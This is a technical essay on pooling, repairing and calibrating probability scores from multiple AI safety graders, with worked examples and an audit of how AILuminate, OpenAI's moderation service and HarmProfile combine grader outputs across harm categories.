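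One grader may cause most of the disagreement between graders on advice. On English responses, pairs of graders gave matching safety verdicts 74% of the time on average. Haiku, which marked most of this advice unsafe, is in five of the 15 pairs. If the other five graders had always called the advice safe and Haiku had called 79% of it unsafe, the average match over all pairs would also have been 74%.

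Rewriting the advice in ten styles without changing its content also changed some verdicts. A single grader's agreement with itself across these versions, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 on safety and from 0.63 to 0.82 on refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found graders contradicting themselves within one answer, describing a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still labelling the response safe.

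The study does not test regrouping, since no grader judged a response against both a broad harm and its parts. But some of its figures suggest that merging categories can hide disagreement. The graders also sorted the prompts into safe, dual-use and unsafe. On the advice group, the share they called safe ranged from 13% for Gemma to 81% for Llama. Merging "safe" and "dual-use" into "not unsafe" narrows the range to between 71% and 99%. Much of the disagreement was about whether prompts were safe or dual-use, a distinction that a coarser report would omit.

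### Replacing scores with the nearest coherent ones

An evaluator who finds that a grader's scores conflict can replace them with the closest scores that don't. Take the grader that gave harm 0.80, violence 0.70 and fraud 0.25. Its probability of safe is 0.20, so its scores for the three exclusive categories add up to 1.15. If $p(c)$ are these scores and $x(c)$ the repaired ones, she can choose the $x(c)$ that sum to 1 and minimize either the squared distance or the relative entropy:

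$$\sum_c \big(x(c) - p(c)\big)^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_c \left( x(c) \ln \frac{x(c)}{p(c)} - x(c) + p(c) \right).$$

The second formula is the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose extra terms allow for scores that don't sum to 1.

Squared distance is smallest when every score moves by the same amount, so she subtracts 0.05, a third of the 0.15 excess, from each. If that would take a score below zero, she sets it to zero and spreads the remaining excess over the others. Relative entropy is smallest when every score changes by the same factor, so she divides each by 1.15.

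| | Safe | Violence | Fraud | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.800 asked directly, 0.950 summed |
| Nearest by squared distance | 0.150 | 0.650 | 0.200 | 0.850 |
| Nearest by relative entropy | 0.174 | 0.609 | 0.217 | 0.826 |

The choice between dividing and subtracting matters far more on a long list. All of Jev's yes-or-no answers in the tests by Li and colleagues were between 0.01 and 0.99. Suppose such a grader rates an output as harmless as that range allows, giving 0.99 to safe and 0.01 to each of 57 harms. The sum is 1.56. Dividing each answer by that sum leaves a probability of harm of 0.37. Subtracting the same amount from each answer leaves 0.02, which is much closer to the grader's apparent judgment.

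The problem with subtraction is that it can turn small scores into zeros. If a grader gave safe 0.30, violence 0.82 and fraud 0.03, the excess would again be 0.15, and the repaired fraud score would be zero. Under the logarithmic pool, that zero would make the pooled fraud score zero whatever the other graders gave, even though this grader had originally given fraud 0.03.

Squared-distance repair moves the grader's scores closer to every coherent set of scores, including the true answer, which is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest. In the example, it reduces the total squared error by 0.0075 whichever category is correct.

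The guarantee covers only the total, so an individual forecast can get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 0.40 on a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 on the candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse. A safety evaluator runs the same risk when she lets poor scores on fine categories change a good probability of harm.

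### Repairing before, after or during pooling

With several incoherent graders, the evaluator has another choice of order. She can repair each grader and then pool, or pool the raw scores and then repair the result. She can also do both at once, by looking for the coherent scores with the smallest weighted total distance from all the graders' scores. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, starts with two flu experts. Amira gives a pandemic in 2019 a probability of 0.5 and no pandemic 0.1, while Benito gives them 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, the combined probability of a pandemic is:

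| Pooling rule | Distance | Repair, then pool | Pool, then repair | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Linear | Relative entropy | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.564 |
| Logarithmic | Relative entropy | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Logarithmic | Squared | 0.500 | 0.564 | 0.500 |

Pettigrew's general result, also set out in his blog post *Aggregating incoherent credences* (2017), is that each pooling rule has a matching measure of distance between credences. All three procedures agree when the linear pool is used with squared distance, or the logarithmic pool with relative entropy. If the measures are swapped, all three answers can differ.

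This follows because the squared repair subtracts a constant from each grader's scores, and the average of the reduced scores is the average score minus the average reduction. The relative-entropy repair divides each grader's scores by a constant, which cancels when the logarithmic pool rescales. For the same reason, the logarithmic pool needs no separate repair step afterwards.

The post states the results for a proposition and its negation, where the subtraction never makes a score negative. On a longer list it can, and then even with the linear pool and squared distance, the result may depend on whether we repair or pool first. Suppose one grader gives safe 0.60, violence 0.70 and fraud 0.02, and another gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The first grader's nearest coherent scores are 0.45, 0.55 and 0. Repairing first gives a pooled probability of harm of 0.675, and pooling first gives 0.653.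 Pooling first is probably better here because it doesn't discard the first grader's small score for fraud.

None of these repairs cures the logarithmic pool's own dependence on the partition, because the repaired graders still split harm differently.

### Missing scores and unequal reliability

Graders often use different category lists. Pettigrew (2022) treats this case in general in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*. In *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues point out that linear averaging requires every expert to be coherent and answer every question, but that real experts are often incoherent and often skip questions. Minimizing the total distance handles both problems, and the evaluator can leave out the terms for questions a grader didn't answer.

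Suppose the grader with 0.20 for safe, 0.70 for violence and 0.25 for fraud has a colleague that answers only the harm prompt, with 0.60. The evaluator looks for three probabilities that sum to 1 and minimize

$$(x_{\text{safe}} - 0.20)^2 + (x_{\text{safe}} - 0.40)^2 + (x_{\text{violence}} - 0.70)^2 + (x_{\text{fraud}} - 0.25)^2.$$

The answer is 0.25 for safe, 0.60 for violence and 0.15 for fraud. Because two graders scored safe, it moves less from its average of 0.30 than violence and fraud move from their scores.

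A refinement called weighted coherent adjustment gives less weight to judges whose answers need more repair. Recent tests of language models offer some support for this. Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the more coherent ones were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Within each of Potash's seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But a grader that always returns one third for each of three categories is perfectly coherent and useless, so weighting by coherence alone could give the most weight to the least informative grader.

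Statisticians who forecast sales or demand have a similar problem, because separate regional forecasts rarely add up to the national forecast. They can keep the regional forecasts and add them up, or keep the national forecast and divide it among the regions. A third method, reconciliation, adjusts all the forecasts together and moves the less reliable ones further. In the three-category example, suppose the evaluator finds that errors on violence and fraud have four times the variance of errors on harm. She would then divide the excess of 0.15 among safe, violence and fraud in the proportions 1 to 4 to 4. The probability of safe falls by only 0.017, and the probability of harm becomes 0.817 instead of the 0.850 that an equal split gives.

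### How much repair improves the scores

Yuan and colleagues tested several kinds of repair on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. For each of 1,587 questions about future events, they generated related questions whose probabilities had to be consistent. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must sum to 1" |
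|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent forecasts, squared distance | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Small model trained to reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than the arithmetic repair did, but it removed only 21% of the incoherence for sets of three or more exclusive outcomes. An evaluator could average repeated answers and then repair the result.

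The trained model did best because it could read the forecaster's reasoning and judge which of two conflicting forecasts was better supported. Without the reasoning, it improved accuracy about as much as the simple repair did. When Yuan and colleagues removed the training penalty for incoherence but kept the reasoning, the Brier score still improved by 9.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from re-examining the evidence rather than from making the forecasts consistent.

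*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracts coherent probabilities from a model's internal representations instead of its written answers. This requires access to the model's internals, which evaluators using a commercial grader usually lack.

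## Accuracy and calibration: what consistency costs

The linear pool gives the same probability of harm at every level, which is useful to an evaluator who publishes both coarse and fine figures, but it has a problem with accuracy. A grader is calibrated if, among all the outputs to which it gives a 0.80 probability of harm, about 80% are harmful, and likewise for every other probability. Averaging the probabilities of several calibrated graders gives a result that is no longer calibrated.

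### Why the average of calibrated graders is too cautious

Suppose half of all outputs are harmful, and two calibrated graders each report either 0.80 or 0.20. Their evidence is independent, as it might be if one reads the text and the other checks the sender's history. When both report 0.80, the odds of harm are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, but the linear pool gives 0.80. When they disagree, the pool correctly gives 0.50. The pool's average squared error is 0.131, compared with 0.160 for either grader alone. Replacing the pool's 0.80 with 0.94 and its 0.20 with 0.06 would reduce the error to 0.118.

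Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this always happens. Any average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts, with nonzero weights, is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate. A short argument shows why. Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one. If a forecast $q$ is calibrated, its covariance with $y$ equals its own variance. So if the pool $p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2$ were calibrated, its variance would have to be $w_1 \text{Var}(p_1) + w_2 \text{Var}(p_2)$. But averaging gives

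$$\text{Var}(p) = w_1 \text{Var}(p_1) + w_2 \text{Var}(p_2) - w_1 w_2 \text{Var}(p_1 - p_2),$$

which is smaller unless the graders always differ by the same amount. Calibrated graders have the same average, so that amount could only be zero.

The theorem assumes calibrated graders, but real ones are often overconfident. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that averaging tends to spread forecasts out, and suggests that this helps explain why the linear pool does well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites similar findings by Hora. In the example, if each grader overconfidently reported 0.94 instead of 0.80, the average would be exactly right when they agreed. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether her pool is too cautious, and has to compare it with labelled outputs.

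### Recalibrating one level or both

If the pool turns out to be miscalibrated, she can pass its probabilities through a curve fitted to the labels. Ranjan and Gneiting use a curve from the beta distribution. A simpler choice, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. The added constant matters when harm is rare. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, a pooled probability of 0.30 falls to 0.219, because the curve pushes every probability away from one half. But if the base rate is 0.05, 0.30 is already high, and if it comes from an underconfident pool, it is probably too low. Choosing the added constant so that the same multiplier stretches the log-odds away from the base rate would raise it to 0.55.

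Recalibration also breaks the agreement between levels. In the running example, multiplying the linear pool's log-odds by 1.5 takes violence and fraud from 0.30 to 0.219 each, which add up to 0.438, but takes harm from 0.60 to 0.648. She has several ways to restore agreement, and they give different answers:

| | Safe | Violence | Fraud | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
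| Recalibrate each figure separately | 0.352 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.648 |
| Then move to the nearest coherent figures (squared distance) | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.578 |
| Raise the three fine figures to the power 1.5 and rescale | 0.435 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.565 |
| Recalibrate harm and keep the 50/50 split | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.648 |

The repair in the third row lowers harm below its original 0.60, although recalibration had raised it. The power rule in the fourth row also lowers it, because sharpening favours the largest single category, which is "safe". The last row keeps the recalibrated figure for harm, but violence and fraud go up instead of down. As with top-down pooling, a different tree would give different numbers.

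A better choice of curves wouldn't solve this. Suppose she gives violence, fraud and harm each their own curve, $g_V$, $g_F$ and $g_H$. The levels agree for all pooled probabilities $x$ and $y$ only if

$$g_V(x) + g_F(y) = g_H(x + y).$$

By the same reasoning as in McConway's theorem, the curves must be straight lines with a common slope $a$. Each line must start at zero or above, or it would turn some small probabilities negative. The recalibrated probabilities for safe, violence and fraud must also sum to 1, so the slope and the three starting values add up to 1. Since no starting value is negative, $a$ can't exceed 1. A slope below 1 makes forecasts more cautious, but the pooled forecasts of calibrated graders need to be made less cautious. A steeper line can work over a limited range. In the two-grader example, a slope of 1.47 around the base rate of 0.50 takes 0.80 to the correct 0.94,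 but it would take 0.90 to 1.09, which isn't a valid probability.

Calibration at both levels is still possible if she looks at whole distributions. Suppose that whenever the pool returns 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the three categories really occur in those proportions, and likewise for every other distribution it returns. Then harm is calibrated too, since its frequency is the sum of the other two. *Combining Predictive Distributions* calls this auto-calibration. Calibrating violence and fraud one at a time is not enough, as this invented case shows, in which the four rows are equally common:

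| Pooled violence / fraud | True violence / fraud | Pooled harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When the pool gives violence a probability of 0.20 or 0.40, violence occurs 20% or 40% of the time on average, and the same holds for fraud. Yet harm is just as common when the pool puts it at 0.40 as at 0.60, so the pool's probabilities for harm are not calibrated. With 58 categories, hardly any two outputs would have the same pooled distribution, so an evaluator could never check auto-calibration directly. In practice she has to choose the few figures that most need to be calibrated.

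### Matching the pool to the score

Accuracy also depends on how she measures it. A scoring rule assigns a forecast a score once the true category is known. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report their honest probabilities. The quadratic rule penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the truth. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the true category.

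Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that each of these rules has a matching pool. They imagine someone who is paid by the score of her own forecast and hires experts, paying each one its weight times its own score. She wants the forecast that maximizes her profit in the worst case. Under the quadratic rule this is the linear pool, and under the logarithmic rule it is the logarithmic pool. Her profit is then the same whichever outcome occurs:

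$$\text{quadratic: } \sum_i w_i \sum_c \big(p_i(c) - p(c)\big)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic: } -\ln \sum_c \prod_i p_i(c)^{w_i}.$$

In the running example, the linear pool scores 0.125 better than the graders' average score under the quadratic rule, and the logarithmic pool scores 0.312 better under the logarithmic rule. This holds whether the output is safe, violent or fraudulent.

The linear pool keeps its guarantee when categories are merged, but the logarithmic pool does not. Applied to the fine categories, the logarithmic pool gives harm a probability of 0.453, although each grader gives it 0.60. If the output is harmful, the pool's logarithmic score on the coarse question is ln 0.453 = −0.79, compared with −0.51 for each grader. If 0.60 is the right probability, the pool scores 0.043 worse than the graders on average. By this standard, an evaluator who reports at several levels and uses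 squared error loses nothing by choosing the linear pool, which is consistent across levels. If she uses logarithmic scores, she has to decide which level matters most.

The choice of score is partly a judgment about which errors are serious. The logarithmic rule treats 0.01 and 0.001 as very different forecasts, while the quadratic rule treats them as almost the same. That difference may matter to someone screening for a rare and catastrophic harm. The guarantee only compares the pool with picking a grader at random by weight, so it doesn't make the pool calibrated. When both graders in the earlier example report 0.80, either pool returns 0.80 with a guaranteed gain of zero, although the correct answer is 0.94.

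A later paper, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), defends the logarithmic pool for calibrated experts. If one expert gives an outcome 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the logarithmic pool gives about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. The lower figure makes sense if the first expert is calibrated, because it must have had strong evidence to go so low. If it isn't calibrated, the pool's loss can be enormous. The paper shows that when experts may be arbitrarily wrong, no method of learning the weights from past scores is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed weights. It then gives a method that works when experts are calibrated, or at least never understate a probability by more than a constant factor. A grader that returns almost zero for every fraud would violate even the weaker condition.

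### Comparisons on forecasts

Most evidence on accuracy comes from yes-or-no forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter aggregation formula on forecasts from over 1,300 experts. The formula averages the experts' log-odds and multiplies the average by a constant. A constant above 1 improved the scores, as one would expect if the experts each had different evidence.

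Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, used simulations to measure how much the wrong rule costs. In one, two sources each described a different reading of a question, and only one reading was meant. In the other, two calibrated sources had independent evidence. The table gives the loss in logarithmic score, in bits per question, compared with reporting the correct probability:

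| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two readings applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |

With a loss of 0.089 bits per round, a gambler who bet according to the average would after 100 rounds have about 1/478 of the wealth of one who knew the correct probabilities. Graders that read the same text probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Tammet and colleagues also warn against judging rules by their verdicts. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, these three rules return 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, so at a threshold of one half they give the same verdict and look equally accurate.

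With language models as the forecasters, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compared rules on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. It sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, set aside the best in each group, and asked whether pairs of weaker ones could match it on the Brier score:

| Rule | Groups with at least one successful pair | Successful pairs, of 1,121 | Pairs at least as good as both members |
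|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Linear, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The group figures overstate success, because each group needs only one success among many pairs. The pair figures are a better guide, and they suggest that learning the weights matters more than choosing between probabilities and log-odds. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model hardly helped the learned linear rule, which succeeded in 12, 11 and 11 groups respectively.

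The learned linear rule differs from a linear pool in that its weights need not sum to 1. If they sum to 0.8, two forecasts of 0.60 become 0.48, so the rule can correct a tendency to say yes too often. An evaluator could scale down harm probabilities in the same way and keep her levels consistent if she used the same weights for every kind of harm and assigned the remaining probability to safe. This is Genest's formula with a fixed distribution that puts all its probability on safe. If she fitted separate weights for violence, fraud and harm, the pooled probabilities of violence and fraud would no longer sum to that of harm. Weights that sum to more than 1 can push the probability of harm above 1. The paper prevents this with a cap, which also breaks consistency.

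More flexible methods may do even better. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the classical averages with a logistic regression and a neural network, both trained on the forecasts of 15 models. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Douven found in 2026 that learned aggregators of both kinds beat the classical pools and every individual model. The logistic regression is a useful control because, if it does as well as the neural network, the gain comes from good weights and not from anything more complicated.

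### Comparisons on model graders

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, ran a similar comparison on graders that choose the better of two responses. The tests included JudgeBench (350 pairs, 38 graders), RewardBench (2,985 pairs, 104 graders) and RewardBench 2 (1,865 pairs, 174 graders). The table gives log loss, which is the negative of the logarithmic score, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.693.

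| | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.568 | 0.348 | 0.629 |
| Votes weighted by log-odds of accuracy | 1.231 | 0.415 | 1.627 |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 1.682 | 0.470 | 1.876 |
| Share of votes, recalibrated | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Dawid and Skene's model, recalibrated | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

On JudgeBench, Dawid and Skene's model picked the better response slightly more often than a majority vote did (70.9% against 70.4%), but its probabilities were much worse than a constant 50%. This is probably because the model treats the graders as independent, so when dozens of them make the same mistake, it gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. Using the share of votes as the probability is a form of linear pooling, which gives less extreme probabilities and so is less prone to this overconfidence.

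Li concludes that recalibration matters more than the choice of aggregator, and that after recalibration, keeping all the graders works better than selecting the most accurate few. But the recalibrated losses look too low to be strong evidence for this. Each wrong verdict has a log loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so an average loss of 0.014 allows errors on at most 2% of pairs. Before recalibration the same model was wrong on 29%, and a smooth curve with three parameters could hardly remove so many errors. In the uncalibrated results, which don't have this problem, selection helped. With a Bayesian weighting rule, keeping only the three most accurate graders raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.9% to 80.3%.

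For ratings on a scale, *AGORA* (2026) weights graders by their estimated reliability and uses correlations between the qualities they rate. On 100 random panels drawn from three benchmarks, it had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than the standard methods tested, and its advantage over the plain average grew as the graders became more uneven. *CARE* (2026) describes a method that merged the preferences of three small models and outperformed a single 72-billion-parameter model on ten benchmarks.

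The comparisons on ForecastBench and Li's benchmarks all used yes-or-no questions at a single level. We can't tell from them whether a rule that is more accurate on violence and fraud is also more accurate on harm, or how much accuracy an evaluator loses by keeping the two levels consistent.

### Learning each grader's error rates

Dawid and Skene's model, from 1979, doesn't average anything. It assumes that every output has one true category $k$, with base rate $\pi_k$, and that grader $i$ returns label $l$ for such outputs with a fixed probability $C_i(k, l)$. The table of these probabilities is the grader's confusion matrix. If the graders err independently once the true category is fixed, the probability of category $k$ given their labels $l_1, \dots, l_n$ is

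$$P(k \mid l_1, \dots, l_n) \propto \pi_k \times C_1(k, l_1) \times \dots \times C_n(k, l_n).$$

This approach treats the graders' reports as data and uses a model simple enough to estimate. An evaluator can fit it without knowing any true categories. She starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, and estimates each grader's error rates as if the guess were right. She then uses those rates to recompute the probability of every category for every output, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. Li points out that a grader that is right 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because she can reverse its answers.

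Researchers now use the model on language-model graders, both as a tool and as a baseline. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine two language models' classifications of how programmers had used AI, starting the estimation from 400 human labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests the model when raters differ in reliability, and counts each language model or prompt variant as a separate rater. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that its own methods were more accurate on UltraFeedback and MMLU, two standard datasets, and *AGORA* found that the older model needed several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops the independence assumption, arguing that language models fail together because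 they share training data, architectures and prompts.

### What merging does to error rates

Suppose a grader labels 90% of violent outputs as harmful but only 30% of fraudulent ones. If 80% of the harmful outputs in a dataset are violent and the rest are fraudulent, the grader catches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of them. If only 20% are violent, it catches 42%. Its error rate for the coarse category "harmful" therefore depends on the mix of harms in the data. With a base rate of 10% for harm and a false alarm rate of 5%, an output the grader flags has a 63% probability of being harmful in the first case and 48% in the second. An evaluator who estimates error rates for harm on a benchmark and applies them to traffic with a different mix of harms will get wrong probabilities, even if she corrects for the base rate of harm.

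Merging violence and fraud into one harm category can also destroy the independence that the model assumes. Suppose three graders each catch 90% of violent outputs and 30% of fraudulent ones, their errors are independent within each kind, and harmful outputs are split equally between the two. All three graders miss 0.1³ = 0.1% of violent outputs and 0.7³ = 34.3% of fraudulent ones, or 17.2% of harmful outputs overall. At the coarse level, each grader misses 40% of harmful outputs, so the model predicts that all three will miss only 0.4³ = 6.4%. An evaluator who trusted this prediction would underestimate the harm that gets past all three graders by a factor of 2.7. If she has no labels, the model may also count much of the fraud as safe, because the votes on fraud look more like the votes on safe outputs than the votes on violence.

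The two levels do agree under a simple condition. Write $a_i(c)$ for the probability that grader $i$ gives some harmful label, right or wrong, to an output of kind $c$, and $r(c)$ for the share of that kind among harmful outputs. At the fine level, the probability that all the graders flag a harmful output is the left-hand side below, and a model fitted at the coarse level assumes the right-hand side:

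$$\sum_{c \in H} r(c) \prod_i a_i(c) \quad \text{and} \quad \prod_i \Big( \sum_{c \in H} r(c)\, a_i(c) \Big).$$

If each grader catches every kind of harm equally often, $a_i(c)$ is a constant $a_i$, and both sides equal the product of the $a_i$ whatever the mix. The same holds for every other combination of flags and misses. If only one grader's rates vary, the two sides still agree, but that grader's coarse rate depends on the mix. If two graders' rates vary, the sides differ by the covariance of their catch rates across the kinds of harm. So coarse error rates are guaranteed to stay correct for every mix only if each grader catches all kinds of harm equally often, however often it confuses violence with fraud.

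Even then, the two fits can give different probabilities for the same output. Suppose 80% of outputs are safe, 10% violent and 10% fraudulent. When an output is harmful, each of two graders names the right kind of harm 80% of the time, the wrong kind 10% and safe 10%. When it is safe, each grader gives each harmful label 5% of the time. Both kinds of harm have a catch rate of 90%, so the condition holds. If both graders flag an output, the coarse model gives a 0.953 probability of harm. The fine model gives 0.970 if they name the same kind and 0.889 if they name different kinds, because two false alarms are less likely to match than two correct detections. The coarse figure is the average of the other two, weighted by how often each case occurs. The two models would always agree on single outputs only if, given which graders flagged an output, the particular labels were equally likely for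 harmful and safe outputs.

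## Auditing and designing a grading pipeline

Anyone who builds a grading pipeline has to put grouping, pooling and thresholding in some order, even if they don't think of it as a decision. MLCommons, OpenAI and HarmProfile each provide enough published detail for an outsider to trace most of the steps from the graders' outputs to the final figure.

### AILuminate: labels first, then a confidential rule

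AILuminate is a chat-model safety benchmark from MLCommons, an organization that runs shared AI benchmarks. Its official English test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards such as hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. According to *AILuminate* (2025), several evaluator models judge every response. Some are safety classifiers and others are general language models with special prompts. Each labels the response safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the type of violation. A combiner then merges the safe-or-unsafe labels into one. In mid-2026 MLCommons still described the grader as a "tuned ensemble" of this kind.

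MLCommons keeps its grader models and combining rule confidential because a developer who had them could filter the responses of the model being tested until it got a perfect score. It discloses only that it chose the rule for its low rate of missed violations and its repeatable results. An outsider can still see several places where the order of steps matters.

The evaluators' probabilities are converted to labels before they are combined. MLCommons tunes this step with a threshold on entropy, $-\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$, which is high when a model is unsure. With only two labels, entropy depends only on the larger probability, so an entropy threshold is equivalent to a probability threshold. For example, rejecting every "safe" label with an entropy above 0.50 amounts to requiring a probability of about 0.80 for safe. Applying thresholds before combining the probabilities discards information.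 If three evaluators put the probability of a violation at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, a majority vote at a threshold of one half returns "safe", but the average probability is 0.62.

The evaluators' judgments are also coarse by the time they reach the combiner. If the confidential rule is a majority vote, voting hazard by hazard would flag the same number of responses or fewer. If the rule flags a response whenever any evaluator does, combining coarse judgments gives the same result as combining them hazard by hazard. Such a rule would fit MLCommons' aim of missing few violations, but so would a majority vote with strict thresholds.

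To calculate hazard grades, MLCommons assigns each violation to the hazard category of the prompt. If a model responds to a defamation prompt by helping with fraud, the violation counts against its defamation grade. This keeps the overall and hazard-level results consistent, because each violation belongs to exactly one hazard and the overall violation rate is the average of the twelve hazard rates. However, some violations are counted under the wrong hazard. MLCommons lists this among the benchmark's limitations and may classify the responses themselves in future versions.

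The grades introduce another order effect. MLCommons divides a system's violation rate by a reference rate, which is the higher of the two best small open models' rates. It takes this reference separately for each hazard and for the overall grade. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%. Suppose there are only two hazards, and one reference model has rates of 10% on weapons and 2% on hate, while the other has the reverse. The reference rate is then 10% on each hazard but 6% overall. A system with a rate of 5% on both hazards would be Very Good on each, with a ratio of 0.5, but Good overall, with a ratio of 0.83.

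In general, the average of the higher rates is between one and two times the higher of the averages, so a system that is Good on every hazard can be Fair overall.

Grades for different hazards are also hard to compare. The grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, a report on the French test, imply reference violation rates of about 30% for weapons, 28% for child sexual exploitation and 10% for hate. A system with a violation rate of 15% on all three would be graded Very Good on weapons, Good on child sexual exploitation and Fair on hate.

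Finally, designing an evaluator to miss few violations affects comparisons between systems. The evaluator has a high rate of false alarms, and MLCommons argues that dividing a system's violation rate by the reference's largely compensates, because both rates have the same bias. Division cancels a bias that multiplies every rate by the same factor, but false alarms mostly add to each rate. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 5% of safe responses. A system with a true rate of 1% then scores 5.95%, and a reference with a true rate of 4% scores 8.8%. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.68, and the grade falls from Very Good to Good. A system with no violations would still score 5%, far from Excellent.

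### OpenAI's moderation service: parents and children

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for text and images. OpenAI's guide, *Moderation*, lists 13 categories. Six are broad (harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence), and seven are narrower versions of these, such as "harassment/threatening" and "violence/graphic". The classifier returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category. According to OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, an input is flagged if any category is flagged.

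OpenAI gives no thresholds in either document, so an outsider who sees only the scores can't reproduce the verdict. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35, which suggests that the threshold for violence is below one half.

The classifier scores broad and narrow categories separately, and nothing in the format forces the scores to agree. Threatening harassment is by definition a kind of harassment, so its probability can't be higher than that of harassment. Yet in the guide's example, an image from a war film, threatening harassment scores 0.0022 and harassment 0.0012. These scores are too small to affect a verdict, and they may come from an older version, since the guide also states that harassment should score exactly 0 for an image without text. But with larger scores,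 the same inconsistency could let a narrow category trigger the overall flag when its parent does not.

An evaluator must build a partition before pooling these scores with other graders' scores. She can subtract the score for threatening harassment from the score for harassment to get "harassment without threats", although in the example this gives a negative number. Self-harm is harder because its two narrow categories, intent and instructions, can apply to the same text, and she can't tell from their scores how often this happens.

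She would also be relying on weaker scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports tests from September 2024 in which every narrow category scored lower than its parent on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Harassment scored 0.832 and threatening harassment 0.637, while self-harm scored 0.841 and self-harm instructions 0.673. This measure tends to be lower for rarer categories, which may explain part of the gap.

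Seven of the 13 categories work only on text, so an image sent alone gets a 0 in those seven, even though the classifier did not check it for them. The evaluator should record these scores as missing, because under the logarithmic pool a 0 for hate or harassment would make the pooled score 0 however high the other graders' scores were.

### Averages and minimums over categories

HarmProfile has a simpler pipeline. For each model and harm category, Ma and colleagues average two numbers, a score for how harmful the model's outputs are and how often GPT-4o-mini judges them more harmful than those of three other models. Since every step is an average, the result is the same whether they average the two numbers or the categories first.

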